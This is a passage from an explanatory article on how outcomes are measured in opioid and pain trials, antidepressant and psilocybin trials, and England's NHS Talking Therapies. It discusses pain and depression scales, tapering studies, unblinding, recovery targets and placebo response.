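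The OPAL trial tested opioids earlier in the course of pain and blinded patients to their treatment. Jones, Day and colleagues in Sydney randomly assigned 347 people who had been in pain for 12 weeks or less to either placebo or up to 20 mg of oxycodone a day (30 MME), combined with naloxone, for up to six weeks (*Opioid analgesia for acute low back pain and neck pain*, 2023). At six weeks, average pain was 2.78 out of 10 with the opioid and 2.25 with placebo. The confidence interval for the difference ran from zero to about one point in favor of placebo, so the opioid is very unlikely to have had a worthwhile average benefit at that stage.

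A year after the trial began, the opioid group still had more pain than the placebo group, according to the *Multidisciplinary expert consensus on clinical diagnosis and therapies for low back pain*. The risk of opioid misuse was 20% in the opioid group and 10% in the placebo group, although treatment lasted six weeks at most. Henry Barry, a professor at Michigan State University, noted in a summary for family doctors that the trial reported only averages, so some patients may have responded well while others did badly. The six-week result is also weak evidence about pain relief in the first few days, when back pain is often at its worst.

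### Whether intensity is the wrong measure

In 2015, before either trial had reported, Ballantyne and Sullivan argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that pain intensity is the wrong measure of success in chronic pain (quoted at length in Anson, 2015, *Should Patients Learn to Live with Chronic Pain?*). One of their arguments was that people who report the most intense chronic pain often have depression, anxiety or a history of drug misuse. If doctors give the strongest drugs to patients with the highest scores, they give them to the people most likely to come to harm and least likely to benefit, which Ballantyne and Sullivan call adverse selection.

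They also argued, in a passage quoted in MPA Media's *An MD Perspective on Chronic Pain*, that many patients, especially those dependent on opioids, can keep their pain scores low only with continuous or rising doses, while their function and quality of life get worse. Other treatments can help people do more and suffer less without making the pain much less intense. For example, a patient may learn to walk the dog despite a sore back, an improvement that a pain score may not reflect.

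*It's time to replace the 0-to-10 pain intensity scale* (KevinMD, 2023), adapted from a book, suggests the PEG scale as an alternative. Patients rate from 0 to 10 how bad their pain is, how much it interferes with their enjoyment of life, and how much it interferes with their general activity. The article calls PEG an important improvement and expresses hope for something more personal. An opioid dose that lowers a patient's pain from 7 to 4 but keeps her asleep on the sofa would improve the first rating and could worsen the other two. All three ratings are still self-reports, so a patient's wish to please the doctor could improve them all.

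Many patients took the argument as a reason to stop treating their pain. *Sensitivity irrelevant to chronic pain* (2015), a post on a chronic-pain blog, replied that chronic pain is still pain, that assessing the intensity of any symptom is part of the standard of care, and that the article conveyed bias against a group of patients. The first two points have some merit. A doctor who never asks how bad the pain is may miss a new fracture or a treatment that has stopped working. The PEG scale avoids this by keeping intensity as one of its three ratings. A patient may also report less suffering because she has given up on relief she could have had, as with the adaptive preferences that Vanier and colleagues describe.

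Patients and clinicians who have seen opioids help for years can also object that trials report averages. In SPACE, 41% of the opioid group had at least 30% less pain after a year, and any of these patients could truthfully report a lasting improvement. But 54% of the group on other drugs improved as much, so many of those who improved on opioids might have done so without them. Patients can't tell whether this is true of them, because they can't observe how they would have felt on a different drug.

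Stopping the drug would not reliably show whether it had been helping her either. Her pain would probably increase if it had been, but could also increase if she had become dependent on it. Ballantyne and Sullivan accept that opioids may be the right choice for patients if the drugs provide lasting help with living, working and enjoying life. The disagreement is mainly about how many such patients there are, and whether a doctor should rely on their own reports that the drugs help.

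### Asking whether pain is tolerable

John Markman, a pain researcher at the University of Rochester, and his colleagues worried that a pain scale starting at zero implies that freedom from pain is easy to attain, Healio's *Is your pain tolerable?* (2020) reports. They tried a simpler question, asking 663 primary care patients, mostly with osteoarthritis or back pain, whether their pain was tolerable. They then asked how bad it had been over the past day.

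None of the patients who scored their pain 1 to 3 called it intolerable, according to NEJM Clinician. Pain News Network's *Is Your Pain Tolerable?* reports that most of those who scored 4 to 6 called their pain tolerable, as did nearly 40% of those who scored 7. The University of South Alabama's flowchart offers hospital patients oxycodone starting at a score of 4. If Markman's patients are representative, a rule like that would offer opioids to many people who consider their pain tolerable.

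*The IPA, a Modified Numerical System for Pain Assessment and Intervention* describes a similar comparison. Of 322 patients, 158 rated their pain as severe on the usual scale, but only 106 called it intolerable on a scale with three options. At least 52 of the patients with severe scores, about a third, therefore did not call their pain intolerable.

Both studies compared answers, but neither tested whether the new question leads to better treatment. Markman suggested that hearing "tolerable" might make a doctor less inclined to start a risky drug. That would be good for a patient who is coping well, but a patient may also call her pain tolerable because she is used to it or doesn't want to seem to be asking for opioids. Pain News Network adds that the question covers a single moment, while chronic pain often flares.

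### When the dose became the target

By the time SPACE reported, American health care had already turned against high doses. In 2016 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a voluntary guideline for primary care doctors on opioids for chronic pain. Ballantyne, one of its expert advisers, was also president of PROP, the group that petitioned to remove pain questions from the hospital survey. The guideline urged caution about raising doses above 50 MME a day and recommended lowering the dose if the harms outweighed the benefits.

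The caution had a basis in evidence. Zhou, Pak and colleagues (2025), in *Association Between Opioid Dosage Tapering and Opioid Overdose*, cite research in which people taking 50 to 99 MME a day had twice the risk of a fatal overdose of those taking under 20, and people taking 100 or more had up to nine times the risk. But comparing people on high and low doses does not establish what happens when one person's dose is reduced. The body of someone who has taken 200 MME a day for ten years has adapted to the drug, so her risk after a cut to 50 may differ from that of someone who has never taken more than 50.

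Some states and health systems nevertheless set strict dose limits with few exceptions, according to Larochelle, Lodi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change*. In the *CDC Clinical Practice Guideline for Prescribing Opioids for Pain*, Dowell, Ragan and colleagues (2022) describe how others misapplied the CDC's earlier advice. Some doctors cut doses rapidly or stopped the drugs without the patient's cooperation, and others dismissed patients altogether. Some institutions applied the thresholds to people with cancer, whom the earlier guideline had excluded. Dowell and colleagues write that these practices contributed to untreated pain, severe withdrawal, overdose and suicidal behavior.

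In late 2015, a pain news site and a patients' foundation surveyed more than 2,000 people in pain about the draft guideline, as Anson reports. Nine in ten predicted that it would make more people suffer than it helped, and large majorities expected more suicides among people in pain. The dangers they named were real, though people who answered such a survey were probably more worried than most patients. Nobody has totaled the guideline's benefits and harms to check whether it made more people suffer than it helped.

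Opioid dose is easier to measure than pain. An insurer can calculate it from pharmacy records without asking the patient, so it does not change when she is being polite or revises her idea of what a 10 on the pain scale means. But a lower dose is useful only if it makes her safer or better, and pharmacy records do not measure either. A clinic can lower its average dose by helping patients manage with less, by cutting them off, or by refusing to see those who take the most. If a patient it turns away starts buying pills from a dealer, her prescribed dose is still recorded as zero.

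### What happened to patients whose doses fell

Fenton, Magnan and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term Risk of Overdose or Mental Health Crisis After Opioid Dose Tapering*, expected patients to be safer once they had got through the difficult first months of a taper. They used insurance records of 19,377 people who had taken a stable dose of at least 50 MME a day for a year before it was cut by 15% or more. They compared each person's record before the taper with their record from one to two years after it began.

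Emergency visits and hospital stays for overdose, withdrawal or alcohol intoxication rose from 3.5 to 5.4 per 100 people a year, an adjusted rate ratio of 1.57. Mental health crises, such as a suicide attempt or a hospital stay for depression, rose from 3.0 to 4.4 per 100 people a year, an adjusted ratio of 1.52. Both rates at least doubled among people who had started on 300 MME or more, but the increases among those who had started on 50 to 89 MME were small enough to be due to chance.

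Fenton and colleagues compared patients with themselves, so the result could reflect changes in a patient's life but not lasting differences between people, such as a long history of depression. For example, a doctor may taper a patient who has begun to misuse pills or drink heavily for that very reason, and the patient's risk would rise whatever happened to the dose. This is confounding, in which something that leads to the treatment also affects the outcome. The study also required a year of stable doses before the taper, so the "before" period may have been unusually calm. The team partly addressed this by adding patients with equally stable doses whose doctors had not tapered them, and tapering was still associated with more crises.

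A year after tapering began, people who had stopped opioids had about the same rate of overdose or withdrawal as before the taper (1.09 times), while those whose dose had returned to roughly its original level had 2.16 times the earlier rate. These results are harder to explain if a low dose is itself the danger. A failed taper may be dangerous, or the people in the most trouble may have been the least able to stay on a lower dose.

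Larochelle and colleagues tried to remove the main source of confounding by excluding anyone with signs of opioid misuse or addiction. They analyzed insurance records for 199,836 people on stable doses, using a design that imitated a randomized trial. They estimated that over about 11 months, 0.96% of patients would have an opioid overdose or a suicidal crisis if they stayed on a stable dose, compared with 1.10% if they tapered, or roughly one more event for every 670 people. The estimate for stopping abruptly was 1.28%, but too few people had done so to rule out chance.

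The relative increase with tapering was 15%, smaller than Fenton's 57% for a broader set of events. Excluding people who were already having problems may explain some of the difference. The finding still does not support tapering stable patients with no sign of misuse, because tapering was supposed to make them safer.

Two studies from 2025 found fewer overdoses after tapering. Zhou and colleagues followed 12,866 patients of Kaiser Permanente in Southern California, which had a broad program to make opioid reduction safer. All the patients had recently reached six months on at least 50 MME a day. Those who began to taper within the next three months had about half the overdose rate of the others over the following year (hazard ratio 0.52, confidence interval 0.33 to 0.82).

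The program's support may have helped, and people who have taken high doses for months may find it easier to cut down than people who have taken them for years. But confounding could make tapering look safer here than it is, since a patient whose injury is healing needs fewer pills and is also less likely to overdose. The whole study included only 75 people who overdosed, and it did not measure suicide attempts or pain.

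Yang, Prajapati and colleagues (2025), in *Opioid Tapering and Opioid Overdose, Opioid Use Disorder, and Mortality*, studied Medicare patients aged 65 and over. Those whose doses fell by more than 40% a month had 26% lower odds of overdose than those on steady doses, but 28% higher odds of dying from any cause. If health officials judged a dose limit only by overdoses, these data would make it look like a success.

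The taper may not have caused the deaths. Yang and colleagues measured doses over the four months before each death and treated a patient who filled no prescriptions in the last month as having dropped to zero, so someone who spent her final weeks in the hospital might be counted as having tapered rapidly. They adjusted for many illnesses, but that can't fully account for people who were already dying. Raising the dose was associated with double the odds of overdose and 51% higher odds of death, though doctors may also raise doses because a patient is getting sicker.

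All four studies relied on prescription and medical records, which show that a dose fell but seldom whether the patient wanted it to. Larochelle and colleagues mention a review in which tapering seemed to improve pain and function, though the evidence was of low quality. They also mention growing reports of pain and suicidal thoughts after forced tapers. Both could be true if patients who choose to taper do well and those forced to taper do badly.

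### The 2022 guideline and the position in 2026

The CDC replaced its guideline in November 2022. The new version says its recommendations should not become "inflexible standards of care" for whole groups of patients. It gives much fuller advice on tapering and separates the decision to start opioids from decisions about patients who already take them. It also recommends that doctors set measurable goals focused on function and quality of life, which is close to what Ballantyne and Sullivan had proposed.

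Advice against starting opioids had become firmer by 2026. The expert consensus on low back pain strongly recommends against routine opioid use and allows a short, low-dose course for severe acute pain only when anti-inflammatory drugs fail or are unsafe. Froentjes and colleagues advise clinicians to reconsider offering opioids to anyone whose pain is likely to become chronic.

There is much less evidence to guide the care of a woman who has taken 120 MME a day for ten years. SPACE excluded people already on long-term opioids, and her doctor cannot use the tapering studies to predict whether she would be one of the patients who benefit from a lower dose. The 2022 guideline allows them to decide together. But it is voluntary, as the 2016 version was, so its new wording could not undo a state law or an insurer's dose limit.

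## Depression scales in drug trials and in England's talking therapy service

No blood test measures depression, so drug companies and health services rely on rating scales. A difference of two or three points on such a scale can determine whether a company may sell a drug. In England, the National Health Service (NHS) sets national targets for the share of talking therapy patients whose scores improve.

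### What an interviewer adds

Most antidepressant trials have used the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale, published in 1960. A clinician interviews the patient and rates 17 items. *Resilience and Attachment in Patients with Major Depressive Disorder and Bipolar Disorder* lists the points for each item. Items such as depressed mood, guilt and suicidal thoughts each score from 0 to 4, while three items on insomnia each score from 0 to 2. The total can reach 52, and higher totals mean more severe depression. Healthy volunteers average about 3, and trials usually count 7 or less as remission.

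Patients fill in the PHQ-9 themselves, and its nine answers add up to a total between 0 and 27.

The Hamilton score is not a patient-reported outcome, because a clinician interprets the answers, but she still relies mostly on what the patient tells her. She can see that he moves slowly or can't sit still, but not that he feels guilty or lay awake at four that morning. Most items can't be checked by physical measurement. Weight loss can, and *Exploring Patient Empowerment in Major Depressive Disorder* explains that this item has two versions, one based on what the patient or his relatives say and the other on weighing him repeatedly.

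A good interviewer can improve on a questionnaire by asking follow-up questions, or by noticing that a patient who says he is fine can barely speak. But if the patient starts giving more hopeful answers, most of his ratings will improve whether or not he feels better.

### How a sedative could pass for an antidepressant

Antidepressants typically lower scores on the Hamilton depression scale by about two points more than placebo does. Irving Kirsch and colleagues analyzed published and unpublished trials from the FDA's files and found an average difference of 1.80 points, according to the review *SSRIs*.

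The three insomnia items cover trouble falling asleep, waking in the night and waking too early, and together are worth up to 6 points. If a drug caused six in every ten patients to score one point lower on each item than they would on placebo, it would beat placebo by an average of 1.8 points from sleep alone. Hieronymus, Jauhar and colleagues (2020) point out in *One (effect) size does not fit at all* that a sedative could in theory outperform placebo this way without improving mood or the ability to feel pleasure.

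The patients would have benefited from sleeping better, but a doctor could not tell from the total score that the drug had left their despair unchanged. The PHQ-9 has much the same weakness, because its one question about sleep carries 3 of the 27 points, nearly the same share as 6 out of 52. That question also covers sleeping too much, so a drug that turned short nights into twelve-hour ones might not improve the score.

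Improved sleep does not explain why selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), the most widely used antidepressants, outperform placebo on depression scales. Hieronymus and colleagues reproduce results for each scale item from short trials in which 6,669 adults took an SSRI or a placebo.

| Part of the Hamilton scale | Advantage of SSRIs over placebo, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Depressed mood | 0.40 |
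| Psychic anxiety, such as worry | 0.30 |
| Guilt | 0.26 |
| Insomnia (early, middle, late) | 0.08, 0.07, 0.13 |
| Weight loss | −0.06 |
| All 17 items | 0.27 |
| Six core items | 0.35 |

SSRIs helped most with depressed mood and hardly at all with sleep. They also have side effects, such as stomach upsets and sexual problems, that an interviewer may score as symptoms of depression. The full scale can therefore overstate how well a sedating drug treats depression and understate how well an SSRI does. The Danish psychiatrist Per Bech chose the six core items well before SSRIs existed, so they weren't picked to favor these drugs. But companies now have a reason to prefer the full scale for a sedating drug and the six-item scale for an SSRI.

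### Inflated scores at entry

Antidepressant trials usually admit only people who score above a set minimum, and the interviewer usually knows that minimum. Hieronymus and colleagues note that staff are often under pressure to recruit, which can push up patients' scores at entry.

Suppose a trial requires a depression score of at least 20, and a man's answers merit an 18. Several of his answers fall between two ratings, so the interviewer can enroll him by rounding two of them up. Six weeks later she has no reason to round up, and scores him 18. He has apparently improved by two points, about as much as the typical advantage of a drug over placebo, though nothing about him has changed.

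Some of this happens even with scrupulous interviewers, because people are more likely to reach a minimum score during a bad week, and many then drift back towards their usual state, as in the asthma trial.

Random assignment spreads the inflated scores across both groups, so the false improvement raises the placebo and drug results by about the same amount. The drug's advantage doesn't grow, and it may shrink because people who were only mildly depressed have less room to improve. Inflation therefore hurts the company that pays for the trial but benefits a clinic that earns a fee for each recruit. Companies can remove the temptation to inflate scores by not telling interviewers the minimum score for entry.

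Inflated entry scores also affect the argument over whether antidepressants help enough to matter. Kirsch, Jakobsen and Gluud have proposed that a drug should beat placebo by about seven Hamilton points to count as minimally useful. The figure comes from 43 trials of the antidepressant mirtazapine, in which the scores of patients whom doctors called "minimally improved" had fallen by an average of seven points. If interviewers had inflated the entry scores, part of that fall did not reflect real improvement.

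Hieronymus and colleagues raise a more serious objection, that the seven points describe one patient's improvement since the start of treatment, not the difference between two groups. Placebo groups usually finish with an average below 14. To beat placebo by seven points, a drug would have to bring its own group's average below 7, which would mean almost everyone taking it was in remission after six or eight weeks. That is a good reason to reject the seven-point rule, but it doesn't show that a two-point difference is worth having. To judge that, Hieronymus and colleagues suggest counting how many people recover and asking patients about their wellbeing and what they are able to do.

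### When patients can tell what they took

Psilocybin, the hallucinogen in magic mushrooms, is hard to disguise in a trial. Michael Bogenschutz and colleagues (2022) compared it with an antihistamine in people who drank heavily, and about 94% of participants correctly guessed which drug they had taken in the first session. Random guessing would have been right about 50% of the time.

This is functional unblinding, and it can affect both groups. In its final guidance on trials of psychedelic drugs, quoted by Al-Faruque (2026) in *Psychedelics*, the FDA warns that people who notice the drug's effects may expect to get better, while people who notice nothing may expect not to. A person who has waited years for a new treatment, prepared for a day-long session and then felt nothing has good reason to be disappointed. If she then reports worse symptoms, or less improvement than she would have in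 an ordinary trial, the drug's measured advantage grows even though the drug is no more effective.

Interviewers who call from another city and know nothing about the session can't correct for this, because they have to ask patients how they feel.

The largest trials so far come from Compass Pathways, a company developing a synthetic psilocybin called COMP360 for treatment-resistant depression (depression that has persisted despite other treatments). The trials used the Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS), another scale scored by an interviewer, which runs from 0 to 60. In COMP005, patients took one dose of psilocybin or an inert placebo. In COMP006, they took two doses of 25 mg, 10 mg or 1 mg, three weeks apart. The 1 mg dose was too small to have much effect.

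The group sizes in the table come from Derman (2026), *COMP360 Psilocybin NDA Submitted to FDA for Treatment-Resistant Depression*. The company gave the changes in each group in a webcast, as reported in Healing Maps' *Compass Pathways Delivers Two Positive Phase 3 Results for Psilocybin in Depression*.

| Trial and treatment | Patients | Average improvement after six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| COMP005, placebo | 87 | 1.2 |
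| COMP005, 25 mg once | 171 | 4.9 |
| COMP006, 1 mg twice | 143 | 3.7 |
| COMP006, 10 mg twice | 142 | 6.3 |
| COMP006, 25 mg twice | 296 | 7.6 |

The company estimated that 25 mg had an advantage of 3.6 points over placebo (confidence interval 1.5 to 5.7) and 3.8 points over 1 mg (1.8 to 5.8). Each difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The placebo group in COMP005 improved very little, by just 1.2 points. These patients had been depressed for a long time (in COMP006 the current episode had lasted more than three years on average), and such people seldom get better by themselves. But similar patients given 1 mg in COMP006 improved by 3.7 points. They may have been less disappointed because they knew everyone in their trial was getting some psilocybin, and the extra attention from a second session may also have helped. If the COMP005 placebo group had also improved by 3.7 points,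 the gap between drug and placebo would have been 1.2 points instead of 3.7.

Many people can feel a 10 mg dose, so the 10 mg and 25 mg groups probably had more similar expectations than the 25 mg and placebo groups. The 25 mg group did better than the 10 mg group by only 1.3 points. Expectation could therefore account for part of the 3.8-point difference, although the 1.3 points may understate psilocybin's effect, since 10 mg may itself be a useful treatment.

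Compass's chief medical officer, Guy Goodwin, said in Psychiatric Times' *Phase 3 Program Investigating COMP360 Psilocybin for Treatment-Resistant Depression* (2026) that only about 5% of participants had used psychedelics before. He regards earlier use as a serious threat to blinding. Excluding experienced users reduces the number of people who arrive convinced that the drug will help them, but it does less to preserve blinding, because someone who has never taken psilocybin will still notice the visual distortions it causes.

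### Whether people guess right because they got better

Patients can guess their treatment correctly even when blinding has not failed. In a trial of a drug with no noticeable side effects, 60 in 100 patients might improve on the drug and 40 in 100 on placebo. If everyone who improves guesses "drug" and everyone else guesses "placebo", 60 in 100 patients in each group will be right. Their guesses beat chance because the drug worked, and they have not biased the result.

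This defense suits ordinary antidepressants better than psilocybin. In COMP006, 39% of patients on 25 mg improved by at least a quarter after six weeks. If patients judged only by such an improvement, about 39% of that group would guess that they had taken the full dose. Bogenschutz's participants guessed correctly far more often, though they had a different condition. The hallucinations also begin within hours, before anyone can know whether a depression has lifted for good. Investigators can reduce the ambiguity by recording patients' expectations before the session and their guesses on the day of the session.

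A drug can also work in people who know they took it. BioCentury (2025) argued that the best answer to suspicions of bias is a benefit too large and lasting to attribute to bias alone. A gap of 3.6 points out of 60 may not be that large. In an earlier Compass trial of 233 people, 25 mg had outperformed 1 mg by 6.6 points after three weeks. In *Cautious Optimism, Lingering Questions*, Hardman reports that Joost Breeksema, a researcher in Groningen, wondered whether the smaller gap in the bigger trial was closer to the true effect. Breeksema also suspected that the average hides differences between people whose lives changed, people who felt no benefit and people who got worse.

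The evidence on whether the benefit lasts is better, but still imperfect. Goodwin reports that the psilocybin group in COMP005 continued to do better than the placebo group for 26 weeks. However, patients could start taking ordinary antidepressants after the first stage, and Compass did not yet know how many had when it presented the results.

*New 52-Week Topline Open-Label Data from Phase 3 COMP005 Trial* (Kuntz, 2026) reports that patients from the 25 mg group who took a further dose in the last stage had improved by about 13 points after a year, compared with 4.9 points for the whole group at six weeks. By then everyone knew what they were taking, there was no placebo group, and the later figure covers only those who took the further dose. That dose may have helped, but so may anything else that improves depressed people's scores over a year.

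Compass called an improvement of 25% or more clinically meaningful in these trials, whereas its earlier trial counted a patient as responding only after an improvement of 50%. For someone who starts at 32, the required improvement fell from 16 points to 8. There is a case for a lower threshold in people whom other treatments have failed, but the 39% of patients who met it can't be compared with response rates that use the older definition.

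### The FDA's decisions on psychedelics

In August 2024, partly for this reason, the FDA refused to approve the psychedelic MDMA (ecstasy) with therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder. Seven years earlier it had given the treatment a designation reserved for promising drugs, according to *Psychedelics and FDA Approval* in the Yale Journal on Regulation. Psychiatric Times (2026) lists the agency's concerns as study design, functional unblinding and how long the benefit lasted.

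The FDA has since become more flexible about how companies address the problem. Its final guidance in July 2026 allows them to compare a psychedelic with a low dose of the same drug, or with a different drug that produces some similar sensations. In September, senior FDA officials wrote that they might still want a trial with an inert placebo because it helps show which side effects the drug causes (Mezher, 2026, *FDA to consider ‘innovative approaches’ to psychedelic drug development*). Compass has one trial that uses a low dose as the comparison and one that uses an inert placebo.

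Compass completed its application on November 9, 2026. A week earlier, Psychedelic Alpha's *Usona Files Psilocybin for Depression NDA as Race With Compass Tightens* (2026) reported that the Usona Institute, a Wisconsin nonprofit, had applied for approval of its own psilocybin treatment for major depression. It also reported that the company seeking approval for MDMA, now named Resilient, had reapplied over the summer. On November 20, Compass and Usona were still competing for the first approval (Parrish, 2026, *Will the first approved psychedelic become a blockbuster?*). Both hold vouchers for a faster review, which has a target of one to two months (Kuntz, 2026, *NDA Submission Complete*). Even after an approval, federal and state authorities would have to reclassify psilocybin before anyone could sell it as a medicine.

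### How NHS Talking Therapies counts success

England's talking therapy clinics need good scores every month, while a drug company needs them once or twice, when its trials end. The NHS began the talking therapy program in 2008, as Improving Access to Psychological Therapies, to treat anxiety and depression. According to OpenSAFELY, the program publicly promises, among other things, to record the outcome of everyone who receives treatment and to publish the combined results.

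To keep that promise, patients answer the PHQ-9 and an anxiety questionnaire at every session. For most the second is the GAD-7, which has seven questions and a maximum of 21 points. The program then sorts patients by four definitions:

- Caseness means a score high enough to count as a clinical case, which is 10 or more on the PHQ-9 or 8 or more on the GAD-7.
- Recovery means that a patient who started at caseness finishes below the cut-off on both questionnaires.
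- Reliable improvement means a fall of at least 6 points on the PHQ-9 or at least 4 on the GAD-7, with no rise of that size on the other.
- Reliable recovery means that the patient meets the definitions of both recovery and reliable improvement.

The 6-point rule is meant to screen out random variation. If a stable patient's scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, two of them will differ by more than 5.5 points only about one time in 20.

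Each definition gives clinics credit for a different kind of patient. The three in this table have a low anxiety score that doesn't change.

| PHQ-9 at start and finish | Fall | Recovery | Reliable improvement | Reliable recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 to 9 | 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 24 to 13 | 11 | No | Yes | No |
| 15 to 9 | 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The woman whose score falls from 11 to 9 counts as recovered, although she may only have had a slightly better fortnight. The man whose score falls from 24 to 13 does not, although he may have been unable to get out of bed before and now be back at work part-time. For years the program's main target was a recovery rate of 50%, so her two-point improvement helped a clinic more than his eleven-point improvement did.

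For 2024–25, NHS England set targets of 67% for reliable improvement and 48% for reliable recovery. The man now counts toward his clinic's improvement target, and the woman counts toward neither. Reliable recovery requires a patient's score to fall by at least 6 points and end at 9 or below, which still favors patients who start with lower scores. Someone who starts between 10 and 15 needs to drop 6 points, but someone who starts at 24 needs to drop 15. A clinic that cared only about the recovery target would prefer patients with moderate depression to those with severe depression.

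### The national figures

NHS Digital reports that 58,029 referrals finished a course of treatment in June 2026. Of these, 55,518 started at caseness, meaning the patient's symptom scores were high enough to count as a clinical case. The figures for December 2025 and May 2026 show how much the rates can change within half a year.

| Month | Reliable improvement | Reliable recovery |
|---|---|---|
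| December 2025 | 66.5% | 45.8% |
| May 2026 | 68.6% | 48.1% |
| June 2026 | 68.5% | 48.1% |

A rise of 2.3 percentage points in reliable recovery is too large to be due to chance when there are about 50,000 patients a month. Treatment may have improved, or the clinics may have seen people who were less ill. The season may matter too, since people who finish in December answer their last questionnaire in the darkest weeks of the year.

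None of these percentages measures the therapy's effect. The cut-off for caseness, like a minimum score in a drug trial, is more likely to include people when they are having a bad week, and the program has no untreated group to show how many would have recovered anyway.

### Room for gaming, and the evidence for it

A clinic could raise its recovery rates without treating anyone better. Patients complete a questionnaire every session, so a therapist can end treatment after a good score. For example, a woman's weekly scores might be 16, 12, 13, 11, 9 and 12. She counts as a reliable recovery if her therapist discharges her in the fifth week, but not if they meet once more. After seeing the 9, the therapist may sincerely believe that she is ready to leave.

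Therapists can also influence the answers. They usually see the form and may go through it with the patient, who may understate her symptoms because a high score could look like a complaint about someone who has been kind to her. At the start, patients may instead overstate their symptoms if they fear that a low score will keep them from getting a place.

There is little direct evidence that staff do any of this on a large scale. The recovery rate reached the 50% target in 2017 and stayed within about two points of it until 2024. This is some evidence against widespread gaming, because clinics that could produce good scores at will might have kept improving every year. But a clinic that has met its target has little reason to go further, so the plateau doesn't rule gaming out.

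Few checks have come from outside the program. Michael Scott (2018), a psychologist who assesses people making injury claims, interviewed 90 claimants who had been through the service and judged that only about 9% had recovered from their disorder. That is far below 50%, but people seeking compensation are not typical patients and may have reasons to describe themselves as ill. Pay and employment records would be harder to influence. *The impact of Employment Advisors in NHS Talking Therapies* (2026), an official study, uses these records, but it compares patients who had therapy and job advice with patients who had therapy alone, so it can test only the effect of the advice.

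Response shift can also change patients' answers, for reasons unrelated to targets. *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self-reported psychopathology* (Carlier, van Eeden and colleagues, 2019) studied 206 Dutch psychiatric outpatients who filled in a 48-item questionnaire as part of routine care. Their average distress score fell from 66.7 to 57.3. The study also found reconceptualization in questions about mood and reprioritization in those about physical complaints and trouble concentrating, but no recalibration.

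Therapy makes such shifts likely because therapists teach patients what depression is, and a patient's score may go up as he begins to understand his illness. Carlier and colleagues leave open whether these shifts are a bias to remove or one of the aims of treatment.

### People who leave early

The official rates cover referrals that "finished a course of treatment", which means the patient attended at least two treatment sessions before discharge, even if she then stopped coming. Her result comes from her last questionnaire. Because patients complete a questionnaire at every session, a clinic can't improve its figures by losing touch with people who drop out after the second appointment.

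The rates exclude people who leave before finishing a course. In June 2026, 160,175 referrals ended for any reason, and only 36% of them had finished a course. The 26,698 reliable recoveries were 48.1% of the people who started at caseness and finished a course, but 16.7% of all referrals that ended. Treating 16.7% as the success rate would be unfair, since many of the other people referred never started treatment, needed a different service or came only for advice.

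Some people started treatment and did not come back. Healthcare Management's *NHS helps people with mental issues back into work* reports that more than 1.2 million people started treatment in a recent year. At June's rate, about 700,000 a year finish a course. The two figures come from different periods, but that doesn't explain such a large gap. Hundreds of thousands of people a year probably have only one session. A few will have got what they needed from it. A clinic with a weak first session could lose its unhappiest patients at that point, which would raise its recovery rate.

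Early results from the program suggest that when a service measures patients only at the start and end of treatment, missing data usually make it look better than it is. David Clark, who helped to found the program, and his colleagues (2009) evaluated pilot services in Doncaster and Newham, where staff collected short questionnaires at every session as well as a conventional one at the start and end of treatment. People who skipped the final conventional questionnaire had improved less, according to their session-by-session scores, than those who completed it.

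### Whether routine measurement improved care

Before the program, most psychological services in England did not know what had happened to most of their patients. Frequent measurement made it possible to compare clinics and find those where few people got better. It also helps therapists notice when a patient isn't improving, which may be more useful, since a therapist who likes a patient and enjoys their sessions can easily miss this.

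Jaime Delgadillo and colleagues (2018) tested such warnings in a randomized trial with 77 therapists and 2,233 patients in the English service. All the patients answered the usual questionnaires. Half the therapists also had software that compared each patient's scores with those of similar patients and alerted the therapist when a patient was doing worse than expected. The therapist was then to discuss the alert with the patient and look for obstacles to improvement. Among patients who did worse than expected, those whose therapists received alerts finished about one point lower on the PHQ-9.

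The one-point gain is modest and was measured with the same questionnaire that triggered the alerts, so a therapist's extra attention to the score may have affected how patients answered. The trial also didn't measure what the questionnaires achieve without the software, because both groups filled them in. But like the symptom alerts in Basch's cancer trials, the software gave staff a reason to ask what was wrong when a score was bad, and nothing in the trial rewarded them for making the score look good.

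## Pain-drug trials and the prediction of placebo response

A talking therapy clinic looks better whenever a patient's score improves, but a drug company has to show that patients improve more on its drug than on a placebo. Improvement in the placebo group makes that harder to show, so companies that test painkillers have a commercial reason to learn who improves on a placebo and why, so that they can keep that improvement small.

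### How a placebo response can hide a working drug

A large placebo response can make a drug's benefit harder to detect by leaving less pain for the drug to relieve or by making patients' results more variable. It does no harm if the drug simply adds its benefit on top. For example, the difference between drug and placebo is one point whether pain falls by three points on the drug and two on placebo, or by four and three.

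A drug's effect size is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. By a common rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16 ÷ (effect size)² patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the drug's effect. Suppose everyone starts with a pain score of 6, and the drug removes a quarter of whatever pain the placebo response leaves.

| Placebo response | Placebo group ends at | Drug group ends at | Standard deviation | Effect size | Patients needed per group |
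|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 64 |
| 4 points | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 256 |
| 2 points, but more varied | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 100 |

A trial with 100 patients per group would detect the drug's effect about 94% of the time in the first case and 42% in the second. A negative result in the second case would be only partly misleading, because the drug adds only half a point for those patients.

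### Suzetrigine after surgery

Suzetrigine, sold as Journavx, blocks a channel that pain-sensing nerves use to send signals towards the spine and brain. The FDA approved it for moderate to severe acute pain in January 2025, after two large trials in people recovering from surgery.

The primary endpoint in both was SPID48, the sum of pain intensity differences over 48 hours. Investigators subtract each pain rating from the patient's starting rating, weight the differences by time, and add them up. In the drug's earlier phase 2 trials, they used 19 ratings per patient, according to the review *Beyond Opioids*. A patient whose pain stayed two points below its starting level for all 48 hours would score 96.

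Another review, *Suzetrigine*, reports the drug's advantage over placebo as 48.4 (confidence interval 33.6 to 63.1) after a tummy tuck and 29.3 (14.0 to 44.6) after bunion surgery. Dividing by 48 hours gives average differences of 1.0 and 0.6 points on the 0 to 10 scale. Each trial had more than 1,000 patients, enough to detect differences of that size easily.

Patients also got relief sooner with suzetrigine than with placebo. After a tummy tuck, pain took 119 minutes to fall by two points with suzetrigine and 480 minutes with placebo, according to a summary by the physician Mark Ebell. After bunion surgery, the times were 240 and 480 minutes. Neither trial showed suzetrigine to be better than hydrocodone with acetaminophen, a common opioid combination.

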